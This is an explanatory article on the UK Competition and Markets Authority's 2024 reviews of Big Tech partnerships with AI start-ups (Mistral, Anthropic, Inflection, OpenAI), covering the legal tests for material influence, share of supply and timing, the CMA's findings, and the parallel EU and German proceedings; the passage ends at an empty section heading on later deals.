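# The CMA's 2024 merger reviews of Microsoft–Mistral, Amazon–Anthropic and Microsoft–Inflection

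## The claim and the UK merger test

In 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, examined three deals in which a large technology company formed ties with a young AI developer without buying it. Microsoft had formed a partnership with Mistral AI, a French start-up about a year old. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Microsoft had also hired almost everyone at Inflection AI, maker of the Pi chatbot, and licensed Inflection's technology. All three start-ups developed foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

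On 24 April 2024 the CMA published an invitation to comment on each deal, a call for outside views that it issues before deciding whether to open a formal review. Anyone could respond until 9 May. In the invitation on the Inflection deal, *Microsoft Corporation / Inflection AI Inquiry* (2024), the CMA first asked whether the deal had created a "relevant merger situation", meaning a deal that it has legal power to review under the Enterprise Act 2002, and if so, how the deal could affect competition in the UK. In a press release the same day, the CMA (2024) added that an invitation does not start phase 1, its first formal review, which may last no more than 40 working days. An invitation also does not mean that the CMA has power over the deal, and the CMA had drawn no conclusions at that stage.

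On 17 May, the CMA found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral for the deal to be a merger. On 4 September, it found in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that the Inflection deal was a merger, but cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of serious harm to competition. On 27 September, it found in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that the deal was too small in UK terms to fall under the merger rules, and did not decide whether Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic.

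### Control without a purchase

Critics saw the same strategy behind all three deals. They argued that a large company can control an AI start-up without buying it. It can take a minority stake, supply the compute (the computing power needed to train and run models, usually rented from a cloud provider), license the models for its own products, and hire the people who build them. Each contract looks ordinary on its own, but together they may give the company most of what it would get from an acquisition. Because nobody has bought the start-up, the deal may never come before a merger authority.

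The fullest statement of this claim is Article 19's *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), submitted jointly that May by six campaign groups: Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute, ICCL Enforce, Article 19, Rebalance Now and Clean Up The Internet. A seventh, the Balanced Economy Project, supported it. The submission called the deals "the next wave of roll-ups" (purchases of many small firms in one industry) and accused the large companies of carefully structuring the deals to avoid scrutiny.

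Their grounds differed from deal to deal:

- On Inflection, they pointed to the departure of the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff. They also cited a licence worth $620 million and a further $30 million to head off legal challenges to the hiring. What remained of Inflection was giving up its own chatbot. They called this a "killer acquisition", one that removes a future rival.
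- On Mistral, they conceded that Microsoft's €15 million was small, but expected the cost of leaving Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to give it far more influence than the sum suggested. They also noted that Mistral, until then known for open models, launched a closed one on the day it announced the deal.
- On Anthropic, they listed the $4 billion, Amazon's position as "primary" cloud provider, an apparent duty to use Amazon's own chips, and early access for Amazon's cloud customers to some features of the models.

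The Inflection evidence is the strongest of these, since the departures and the change of business were public. For the other two deals, the groups had press reports and company announcements but not the contracts, so much of what they wrote about the terms was conjecture. The timing of Mistral's closed model is equally consistent with pressure from Microsoft and with the start-up's own decision to charge for its best product.

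They also quoted people who assumed the deals evaded merger review. A partner at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, had said of the Inflection deal, "You get the IP and team without FTC scrutiny or approval." (The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, is one of the US merger regulators.) Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had said that such deals were falling outside her officials' usual categories. These remarks are good evidence of how investors and regulators understood the deals. They are less relevant to UK law, which has its own definition of a merger, and they do not show whether Microsoft or Amazon could direct what Mistral or Anthropic did.

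The groups wanted all three deals to go to phase 1. They asked the CMA to look for influence over the start-ups and harm to competition. They also asked it to consider whether the contracts were anti-competitive agreements under the Competition Act 1998, which applies even without a merger. They said the CMA should unwind any deal where it found harm.

### The CMA's own suspicion

The CMA had voiced a milder form of the same worry two weeks before the invitations, in its update paper *AI Foundation Models* of 11 April 2024. It counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and called them an "interconnected web". The CMA reasoned that the large companies control things a developer needs, above all compute, and also own the products through which a model reaches its users, such as search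 engines and office software. This gives them the bargaining power to set terms, and they have a motive to use it if a new AI product might threaten a market they already dominate.

The CMA wrote in the paper that some partnerships fall outside the merger rules and that "some may have been structured to seek to avoid them", but it named no deal. It also acknowledged that such partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers, and said that each one needed judging on its own facts. The figure of 90 is therefore less significant than its frequent repetition suggests, because it counts relationships without showing how many of them give anyone control.

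The CMA proposed to use its merger powers more often, partly to find out where their limits lay. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in the press release on the paper that the CMA had been "curious" when it started the work and now had "real concerns". Some reporters went further. On the day of the invitations, Euronews' *UK regulator looks into Microsoft and Amazon's AI partnerships* (2024) stated as fact that large technology companies were investing in AI firms without formal mergers, "bypassing regulation".

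### The companies' reply

Microsoft and Amazon objected to treating their AI deals as mergers. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft's and Amazon's AI partnerships draw UK watchdog scrutiny* (2024), a Microsoft spokesperson said that hiring talent or "making a fractional investment in an AI start-up" was common practice, promoted competition and was not the same as a merger. Amazon called the review of such a collaboration "unprecedented". It said that it had no director or observer on Anthropic's board and that Anthropic still ran its models on several cloud providers.

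These statements reflect a more general argument that few start-ups can find the capital and compute to train a leading model alone, so a new competitor may need a deal with a large company to exist at all. After its case closed, Amazon said that its investment was helping to "spur entry and competition". The update paper partly supports this argument, since CMA officials described the large cloud providers as a key route to scarce compute.

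Both sides agree that young developers depend on large companies for money and computing power, but they disagree about the effect of that dependence. If Anthropic can switch to another cloud provider and choose its own products and customers, Amazon is a supplier and an investor. Otherwise, Amazon may have something closer to control. UK merger law has a test for distinguishing these cases, and it covers weaker forms of influence than the word "merger" suggests.

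### The test, step by step

The Enterprise Act sets three conditions for a relevant merger situation, and a deal must meet all of them.

**Two enterprises cease to be distinct.** An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and need not be a company. Under the CMA's guidance on jurisdiction and procedure, a group of employees and their know-how may be enough if they allow a particular business activity to continue, but "bare assets" usually are not. Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control. Control has three levels. The highest is a controlling interest, in essence a majority of the votes. The second is de facto control, where one firm decides another's policy in practice without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially influence another firm's commercial policy, which includes its strategy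 and its power to set and pursue its own commercial goals.

Material influence can come from votes at shareholders' meetings or from seats on the board. In the Mistral decision, the CMA also listed other possible sources, including supply contracts and financial dependence, such as when a lender could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower follows a certain policy. The CMA considers all these factors together and gives more weight to a deal's substance than to its legal form. It says it cannot state in advance exactly what will count.

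A company can face UK merger review even if it buys no shares in a start-up, because the law also covers influence gained through contracts and, in some cases, the hiring of a team. If Microsoft or Amazon had gained real power over a developer's strategy, that would have been enough to meet this condition. The critics were asking the CMA to apply existing law, and part of their charge of evasion depends on whether it would do so.

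**The deal is large enough in the UK.** A deal meets this condition if it passes either of two tests. It passes the turnover test if the target's UK turnover exceeds a set sum, which was £70 million in 2024 and has since risen to £100 million. It passes the share of supply test if the two firms together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, or in a substantial part of it, and the deal adds to that share. Both tests measure business done in the UK, so a global investment of several billion dollars does not by itself satisfy either one.

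**The CMA is in time.** The CMA has four months to send a completed deal to phase 2, the in-depth investigation. The four months start when the deal completes or, if the companies kept it quiet, when the facts reach the public or the CMA. The law allows extensions in some circumstances.

The CMA considers competition only once these three conditions are met. Before it can act, it must find that the merger has caused, or may be expected to cause, a substantial lessening of competition. At phase 1, a realistic prospect of such harm is enough to create a duty to refer the deal to phase 2, subject to a few exceptions. At phase 2, a separate group of decision-makers must find the harm more likely than not. The phase 1 standard of "is or may be the case" also applies to whether the CMA has the legal power to review a deal, so when it says at that stage that a deal is not a merger, it means that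 it does not believe the deal even might be one.

The CMA does much of its work before phase 1 opens, in a stage called pre-notification. SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) explains that the CMA uses this stage to collect data and internal documents from the companies, and that its length varies with the case. The formal dates can therefore understate how long the CMA spent on a deal. The official case page, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), lists the inquiry as opening on 16 May and ending on 17 May, but the CMA had written to Microsoft about the deal on 28 March, seven weeks before the inquiry opened.

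### "Found not to qualify" and "cleared"

A deal that fails any of the three conditions gets the label "found not to qualify". The CMA has no power to review it and so does not judge its effect on competition. A deal is "cleared" when the CMA does have power and finds no sufficient prospect of harm. The three cases stopped at different points:

| | Mistral | Inflection | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
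| Enterprises cease to be distinct? | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Size test met? | Undecided | Yes | No |
| Within the time limit? | Undecided | Yes | Undecided |
| Harm to competition? | Not assessed | No realistic prospect | Not assessed |
| Outcome | Found not to qualify | Cleared | Found not to qualify |

The CMA did not need to decide the question of control in the Anthropic case because the deal failed the size test, which was enough to decide the case. It reached a view on competition only in the Inflection case.

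News reports often confused a finding that a deal fell outside the merger test with a clearance. The worst example is the headline of PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI*, because the CMA never decided that question. The article itself gives the real reason for the decision, which is that the partnership failed both size tests. ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* made a similar mistake and also described the Mistral deal as "cleared". Jackson's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* correctly reported that the CMA found the Inflection deal to be a merger and then cleared it.

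The CMA has warned that a lack of jurisdiction does not imply approval. When it later found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify either, its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, said that the decision was not "a clean bill of health on competition concerns", The Independent reported. Such findings also depend on the facts at the time. The CMA ruled on the Mistral partnership "in its current form" and based its decision on Amazon and Anthropic on "the information currently available to it", according to its stock exchange notice, *Found Not to Qualify Decision* (2024).

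## Why Microsoft's deal with Mistral was not a merger

Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership on 26 February 2024, the day Mistral released its most advanced model, Mistral Large. Fortune's *Microsoft's tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024) reported EU interest on 27 February, and two days later the CMA's mergers intelligence committee asked Microsoft for information. The CMA issued its decision on 17 May, eleven weeks after that request.

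The CMA described four parts to the deal:

- Mistral committed to using compute on Azure for a set number of years.
- Mistral committed to offering its flagship commercial models to Azure's customers, also for a set number of years.
- Microsoft bought €15 million of convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares, in this case when Mistral next raised money from investors.
- The two companies might later do research together, for example on models for particular industries or for public bodies in Europe.

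At the companies' request, the CMA removed the length and value of the two commitments from the published decision, so outsiders can only partly check its reasoning.

### How the CMA looks for influence

The CMA's guidance of December 2025 gives examples of the commercial policy that an investor with material influence can affect: the choice of senior managers, the budget, the business plan and major investments. An investor can have material influence without a say in the daily running of the company. The CMA does not have to show that the investor has ever used its influence, because the ability to use it is enough.

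To assess whether an investor has material influence over a company, the CMA usually starts with its shareholding. An investor with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally block special resolutions, which many important decisions require, and the CMA is likely to treat that as material influence. Below 25%, it normally needs something more, such as seats on the board or a contract that makes the company dependent on the investor. It has rarely found material influence below 15%. Ordinary rights that protect a small shareholder's money, such as access to certain information, are unlikely to count.

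### The four possible sources of influence

Microsoft's stake in Mistral was far below any of these levels. At the time of the decision, it held no shares, only bonds that might convert into shares. Struta (2024), writing for S&P Global, put the investment at about $16.2 million and Mistral's valuation at $2 billion. That implies a stake of about 0.8%, in line with the CMA's estimate of less than 1%.

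Microsoft also had no board seat, veto over strategy or special voting rights, any of which can give the holder of a small stake more influence. Other shareholders held an absolute majority of the votes. Microsoft was one of several investors in the bonds, buying €15 million of a €120 million issue in which Nvidia also took part.

The cloud contract was harder to assess, because a developer that cannot train its models without a particular supplier may have to do what that supplier wants, whoever owns the shares. The CMA therefore set out a two-part test for such contracts. The contract must make the developer dependent on the supplier, and that dependence must enable the supplier to materially influence the developer's commercial policy. Warning signs include exclusivity, which can lock the developer in, and terms that limit the developer's commercial freedom, for example by restricting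 how it makes money from its technology.

The CMA found neither problem in Mistral's contract with Microsoft. Azure accounted for a "relatively modest proportion" of the compute that Mistral had under contract, and for nearly the whole term Mistral would get most of its compute elsewhere. It had also used other cloud providers before. The contract did not require Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for anything it did. Mistral's use of other providers largely answers the campaign groups' argument about the cost of leaving Azure, because that cost matters most to a company that runs mainly on one provider's machines.

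The CMA applied the same test to the distribution agreement and reached the same result. Azure was the first outside platform to offer Mistral Large, but by mid-May customers could also get the model from Amazon's Bedrock service, the data company Snowflake and Mistral itself. The CMA noted, however, that such platforms might one day give their owners control over how models reach customers. The agreement mentioned joint research only as a possibility, and the CMA thought this unlikely to give Microsoft influence.

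The CMA said that it had considered all these factors "in the round", but the published decision goes through them one at a time and has no separate passage on their combined effect. On compute, distribution and research, the CMA found influence unlikely "in the absence of other factors conferring influence". This factor-by-factor analysis was good enough for Mistral, where every factor was weak. The decision is little help in judging a developer that got half its compute, a fifth of its money and its main sales channel from one company, because the combined effect would then be the central issue.

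### Was the case worth opening?

Microsoft welcomed the decision, but others asked why the CMA had looked at the deal at all. Camilla de Coverly Veale, policy director of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology firms, called the case "a real reach" (Gemmell, 2024, *Microsoft partnership with France's Mistral AI won't face British antitrust probe*).

Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, published by the regulatory news service MLex, called the grounds for suspicion "threadbare at best". He compared the deal with earlier cases in which UK regulators had found influence, including a 15% stake in a dairy company and Amazon's 16% stake in the food delivery firm Deliveroo. Both investors also got a board seat. He also pointed to the burden on Mistral, a start-up with a few dozen employees, which had answered a questionnaire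 and made a legal submission before the CMA announced its interest. Under its guidance, the CMA should pursue such a case only if there is a reasonable chance that the deal will warrant an in-depth investigation.

This criticism is persuasive about the stake, because by mid-April the CMA had Microsoft's submissions on the size of the investment, the board and the lack of any veto. It is weaker on compute. The CMA took its figures on Mistral's cloud suppliers from the company's response to a request dated 30 April, six days after the public invitation to comment. Until it had those figures, the CMA could not rule out that Mistral depended on Azure.

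Hirst also complained that the dependency test is too broad. He asked whether it would catch Netflix's use of Amazon's cloud, or Qualcomm's sale of chips to Apple. It probably would not, because Amazon, for example, would also need a way to use Netflix's dependence to steer its business decisions. The CMA stated in its 2025 guidance that economic dependence, exclusivity and close relations are not enough unless they enable one company to influence the other's strategic decisions. Hirst is more convincing when he says that companies cannot easily tell in advance which contracts will attract attention.

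Although its facts were thin, the case established that a cloud contract can in principle give a large company material influence over an AI developer, even without a large shareholding. The law firm Morrison Foerster drew this conclusion in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* and added that the large company need not own any shares. The CMA has since cited the Mistral decision in its guidance, which also explains more fully when a supply contract may be enough. The guidance gives the example of a company that must buy all or much of an important input from one supplier, cannot readily get it elsewhere, and could lose it by pursuing a policy that the supplier dislikes.

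A contract alone will rarely be enough to establish influence, because the CMA says it is more likely to consider contracts when the investor has a sizeable shareholding. The list of possible sources of influence is still open-ended, but the government proposed in January 2026 to replace it with a closed list, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026).

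### Google and Anthropic

Six months after the Mistral decision, the CMA applied the same test to a closer relationship. Alphabet's subsidiary Google had bought shares in Anthropic in several rounds and lent it money that could convert into more shares. Google also supplied part of Anthropic's compute and sold access to Anthropic's models through its Vertex AI platform. In a side letter, a private agreement alongside the main contracts, Anthropic had given Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

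The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (19 November 2024) again found no material influence. All of Google's shares were non-voting, as were any it might get by converting its loans, and it had no right to a board seat. The CMA said Google's consultation rights could in principle be a means of influence, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

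The CMA wrote that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply contracts "to prevent it becoming dependent on a sole supplier". In 2023 Anthropic's primary cloud provider was Amazon, which also sold its models, and Anthropic continued to raise money from a range of investors. The CMA did not treat this as conclusive, because two suppliers can have material influence over a company at once. It therefore also read the companies' internal documents, which showed a great deal of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it concerned the technical side of carrying out the contracts.

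This is better evidence than the CMA cited for Mistral, which was mainly the contracts and what the companies told it. The finding does not apply to Amazon, which supplied more of Anthropic's compute than Google did.

The law firm Weil objected to the CMA's grounds for taking the case. Google's investments had been public for longer than the four months the CMA has to act. According to Weil, the CMA argued that the side letter restarted this period, because the latest version dated from August 2024 and was not public. Weil warned that this could expose many partnerships to late review. Weil also suggested that the letter's contents had not affected the outcome. This is less convincing, because the consultation rights came from that letter and the CMA examined them at some length.

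### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was closer still. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, having invested more than $13 billion, and had been its exclusive supplier of compute for years. It also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still use that technology itself. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation. The CMA had already relied on the same view in the Inflection case, where it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's.

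Even so, the CMA could no longer review the influence Microsoft had gained over OpenAI in 2019, because the time limit had passed. It had chosen not to investigate then, since the industry was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In early 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the CMA looked at the partnership again and concluded that the level of influence had probably not changed.

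A move from one level of control to a higher one can count as a new merger. The OpenAI case therefore depended on whether Microsoft had gone from material influence over OpenAI's policy to de facto control, which is the power to decide that policy. The CMA acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between the two.

The CMA began its investigation because of events at OpenAI in November 2023. On the 17th, the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired him, and it then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. On the 21st OpenAI announced his return, along with a largely new board.

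The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return to OpenAI. The board had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing him, and Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition, and the views on the new board that Microsoft gave through Altman were not decisive.

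Microsoft had limited formal rights over OpenAI for an investor of its size. It could not appoint a director, and most of its vetoes were standard investor protections. From December 2023 it could send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board, but it gave up that right in July 2024. The internal documents, though, showed regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and occasions when Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. However, OpenAI also had other sources of funding. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from other investors, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks.

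Unlike Mistral, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for compute. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control over that compute. This control had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some partners that used other clouds.

In January 2025, near the end of the investigation, Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go to other suppliers for whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build more of its own capacity, mainly for research and training, which made the $100 billion Stargate data centre project possible. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. Even after these changes, the CMA thought that supplying compute gave Microsoft a high degree of influence over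 OpenAI.

On 5 March 2025, 15 months after first inviting comments and one day after formally opening its inquiry, the CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained compute elsewhere and pursued deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. Because Microsoft's level of control had not risen, there was no new merger and the CMA had no power to review the partnership. *Open and shut*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, concluded that such examples of independence will be important evidence in future cases.

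The CMA gave particular weight to the new compute terms, so this finding is a weaker guide to the earlier relationship. Macfarlanes suggested that the companies might have changed parts of the partnership in response to the investigation. The CMA decided only whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in March 2025, and did not say whether it had in 2023, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for nearly all its compute.

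The definition of control was wide enough from the start to cover Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which is the critics' best example of a large company gaining lasting influence over an AI developer without a merger review. The CMA did not review the deal in 2019, when OpenAI had no UK products and the deal would have struggled to meet either size test. By the time ChatGPT made OpenAI important, the four-month limit for a review had long passed.

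## Why Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff was a merger and was cleared

In the Mistral case, the CMA asked whether Microsoft could influence another company. In the Inflection case, Microsoft had already hired the key staff, so the CMA had to decide whether those staff, and the rights that came with them, amounted to a business that Microsoft had taken over.

Microsoft announced the deal on 19 March 2024. Suleyman became chief executive of a new organisation within the company, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's team joined Microsoft too, according to the CMA. Four agreements accompanied the job offers:

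- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to waive any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged an existing credit line to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- Microsoft agreed that some of the former Inflection staff would give their old company technical support for a transition period.

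The CMA removed the prices and the number of employees from the published decision. Press reports at the time put the combined price of the licence and the waiver at about $650 million.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright had not been an option because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Inflection's chatbot, Pi, its users or another trademark. Those reasons are commercial and unrelated to merger review. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported them "to an extent" but that some pointed to additional motives. It removed those motives from the published text, so outsiders cannot tell whether avoiding review was one of them.

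### When a team counts as a business

The leading authority is the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *SeaFrance*, a case about the assets of a former cross-Channel ferry operator. The court distinguished between a buyer that takes over a working business and one that gets only what it could have got by buying equipment or hiring staff separately on the open market. Merger law covers the first buyer but not the second, which has acquired "bare assets" and is simply growing.

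To tell the two apart, the CMA looks for "economic continuity", meaning that at least part of the old business continues under the buyer. It asks whether the buyer gained more than it could have by acquiring the same assets one by one. If so, it asks whether the extra value comes from the assets having already been combined in the old business.

The CMA answered yes to both questions. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, which could start work on Microsoft's products at once. Recruiting the same number of engineers from different companies would not have achieved that. The CMA also thought staff were unusually important in this industry, because models go out of date quickly and existing technology soon loses its value without people to keep improving it.

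On this reasoning, the core team and its know-how alone were enough to count as an enterprise. The licence and Microsoft's access to computing clusters reinforced this conclusion, but the CMA said it would have reached the same view without the clusters. The finding about the team is the decision's most important legal point for anyone worried about evasion, because it means a company cannot escape UK merger review merely by leaving the start-up's shares, products and patents behind.

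### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people, each of whom had chosen to resign and had accepted an individual offer. It said that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, so it could not know how many would come, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

The CMA replied that the form of the contracts was not decisive, because the core of the team had moved. It also pointed out that Microsoft needed the waiver before it could make its offers, which went to all of Inflection's employees. This is a strong answer, since a company merely competing for staff does not normally pay the other employer and its shareholders for permission first. Microsoft's willingness to hire people individually showed only that AI researchers were in demand.

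Microsoft also argued that the licence was non-exclusive and was meant to let the new employees use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. It added that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology, and could sell or license them as it liked.

Microsoft's explanation of the licence partly helps the CMA's case, because it confirms that the team was going to use at Microsoft what it had developed at Inflection. Inflection's ownership of Pi is a better objection. But part of a business can be an enterprise, so the CMA needed to show only that the work of developing consumer AI products had moved to Microsoft, not that Microsoft had taken over Pi. It found that the team was continuing that work on Copilot.

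Microsoft also argued that Inflection was an "AI studio" whose consumer and business products could not be separated, and that this combined business had not continued at Microsoft. The CMA found that Inflection's plans for business customers were at an early stage before the deal, while most of its staff worked on personal AI.

The finding of continuity is hard for outsiders to check because the CMA removed nearly all the relevant quotations from the published decision. The CMA relied on papers for Microsoft's board, on what Suleyman told Inflection's employees when he announced the deal, and on planning documents from both companies. The decision also sets no minimum number or proportion of staff, so it is a clear guide for a deal that moves almost a whole team but a much less certain one for a deal that moves a third of it.

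### How ChatGPT brought the deal within the rules

The deal still had to be large enough in the UK. It failed the turnover test, which left the share of supply test. The law gives the CMA wide discretion over which goods or services to count and how to measure them. It chose chatbots, and measured each one's share by visits to its website from the UK in February 2024, the month before the deal. The data came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, and covered 14 chatbots. The published decision gives only ranges:

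| | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Gemini (Google) | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi (Inflection) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi together | 60–70% | 60–70% |

The combined share was far above the required 25% and Pi added to it, so the deal met the share of supply test. But nearly all of that share came from ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI.

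Without ChatGPT, the deal would have failed the test on this measure. The CMA did not say so, but it follows from the published ranges, which put Copilot and Pi at no more than 5% each, or 10% together. The CMA's power to review the Inflection deal therefore depended on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which the CMA was still investigating. On these figures, a technology company with an equally small chatbot and no such partner could have hired the same team without meeting the test.

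The data left out visits through mobile apps and use of chatbots built into other products, such as Copilot in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft had also chosen the 14 chatbots itself, and said it had done so on an ad hoc basis to help the CMA. These gaps hardly affect the result with ChatGPT included. Even if the combined share was only 60%, the missing chatbots would have needed 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 combined to bring it down to 25%. The gaps matter more to the calculation without ChatGPT, because better data might have given Copilot a larger share. The CMA might also have found another measure on which the deal passed.

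Microsoft's more basic objection was that the deal had added nothing to its share, because its new employees did not own or offer a chatbot and Pi's users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA replied that the team had supplied chatbots through Pi before the deal and was now doing so through Copilot. It treated Pi's share just before the deal as the best available measure of the team's strength.

This is the least comfortable step in the decision because it credits Microsoft with users it never received, although the test is about the supply of a service. Without this step, a buyer could avoid the test by hiring the people who make a product and leaving its customers behind.

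The CMA was also in time, but only because extensions allowed by law gave it until 20 September to refer the deal to phase 2. The companies had agreed to an extra 20 working days, and the time limit was suspended from 9 May to 12 June because of failures to comply with formal information requests.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA then examined competition in two global markets, consumer chatbots and foundation models. It considered one kind of possible harm, that Microsoft had removed a rival that had forced it and others to keep prices down, maintain quality or develop new features.

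Pi was a small rival, ranking 10th of 14 chatbots by UK web visits and much smaller than the 9th. Its share stayed roughly flat from January to April 2024, while visits to many of its competitors grew. The CMA accepted that market shares are a poor guide to an industry changing this fast, and used them mainly to show Pi's relative size and direction.

Microsoft's internal documents are stronger evidence, since companies usually keep track of the competitors that worry them. Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of several other developers, but only a few documents mentioned Inflection, and none showed Microsoft reacting to Inflection's plans. Documents from a company whose name the CMA redacted referred to Inflection a few times, from late 2022 to mid-2023, as a possible competitor in developing artificial general intelligence. That company's later documents tended to stress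 how it and Inflection differed.

Inflection had tried to distinguish Pi by its emotional intelligence, meaning its ability to respond to users' feelings in a natural, supportive way. Pi also performed about as well as many competitors on general benchmarks. But rivals told the CMA that other chatbots had similar emotional abilities, and several rivals were not focusing on them. Almost no rivals could judge how good Pi's were, partly because no objective measure existed and partly because they did not know the product well. Their unfamiliarity with Pi is reasonable evidence that it was not putting pressure on them in 2024, but much weaker evidence about how strong a competitor Inflection might have become.

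The CMA considered Inflection's future, and under its guidelines it did not have to show that the company's next products would have succeeded. It concluded that Inflection would have struggled to win customers and that rivals could easily have copied its features. Microsoft had argued that Inflection had so few users that their subscriptions were unlikely to pay for developing new models. The published text leaves out most of the evidence on Inflection's difficulties, and some of the CMA's information about the company came from Suleyman, who by then worked for Microsoft.

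The case for harm was even weaker in foundation models. Inflection had only begun to approach business customers, and the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw nothing distinctive in its models. One said OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities.

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal at phase 1. Its findings count against the campaign groups' description of a "killer acquisition", at least if that means the removal of a rival that Microsoft had reason to fear. They do not explain why Microsoft would reportedly pay $650 million for the team and technology of such a weak competitor. One explanation is that the team was worth far more with Microsoft's money and computing power than alone. The competition test compares the deal with what would have happened without it, so it treats the loss of a talented team with poor prospects as a small loss of competition.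 The CMA also looked only at the loss of Inflection as a competitor. It did not assess whether the largest companies might harm competition by gathering up scarce AI researchers, although two rivals had named Inflection's engineers and leaders as its main strength.

### The same deal in Germany and the EU

The European Commission and Germany's Bundeskartellamt agreed that the deal was a merger, but neither could review its effects. The Commission (2024) concluded that Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models. Because Inflection had announced a move to a different business, the Commission regarded the agreements as a lasting change in the market and therefore a "concentration", the EU's term for a merger.

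The deal was below the EU's turnover thresholds, but Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine smaller deals. The Commission invited requests, and seven states made them. But on 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a member state cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. The court also said that the Commission may not encourage such referrals, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter without a decision.

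The Netherlands was one of the seven. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it had feared the loss of an innovative new entrant, and cited rapid growth in Inflection's user base. The CMA found a flat share in early 2024, though the two may refer to different periods. ACM had not investigated the deal's effects and said only that they should be investigated. It asked for a "call-in power" to review selected deals below the usual thresholds.

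Germany came closer to reviewing the deal. Its merger law covers deals worth more than €400 million even when the target has little turnover, as long as it has substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) called the Inflection deal a de facto takeover and found that it exceeded €400 million. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users to meet the operations requirement, so the authority ended its inquiry in November 2024. Its president, Andreas Mundt, has since proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's likely future operations in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr.

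All three authorities thus judged the deal by its substance rather than its legal form. The UK could go further because its share of supply test is unusually flexible and the CMA counted ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's.

### Later deals that combined hiring with a licence

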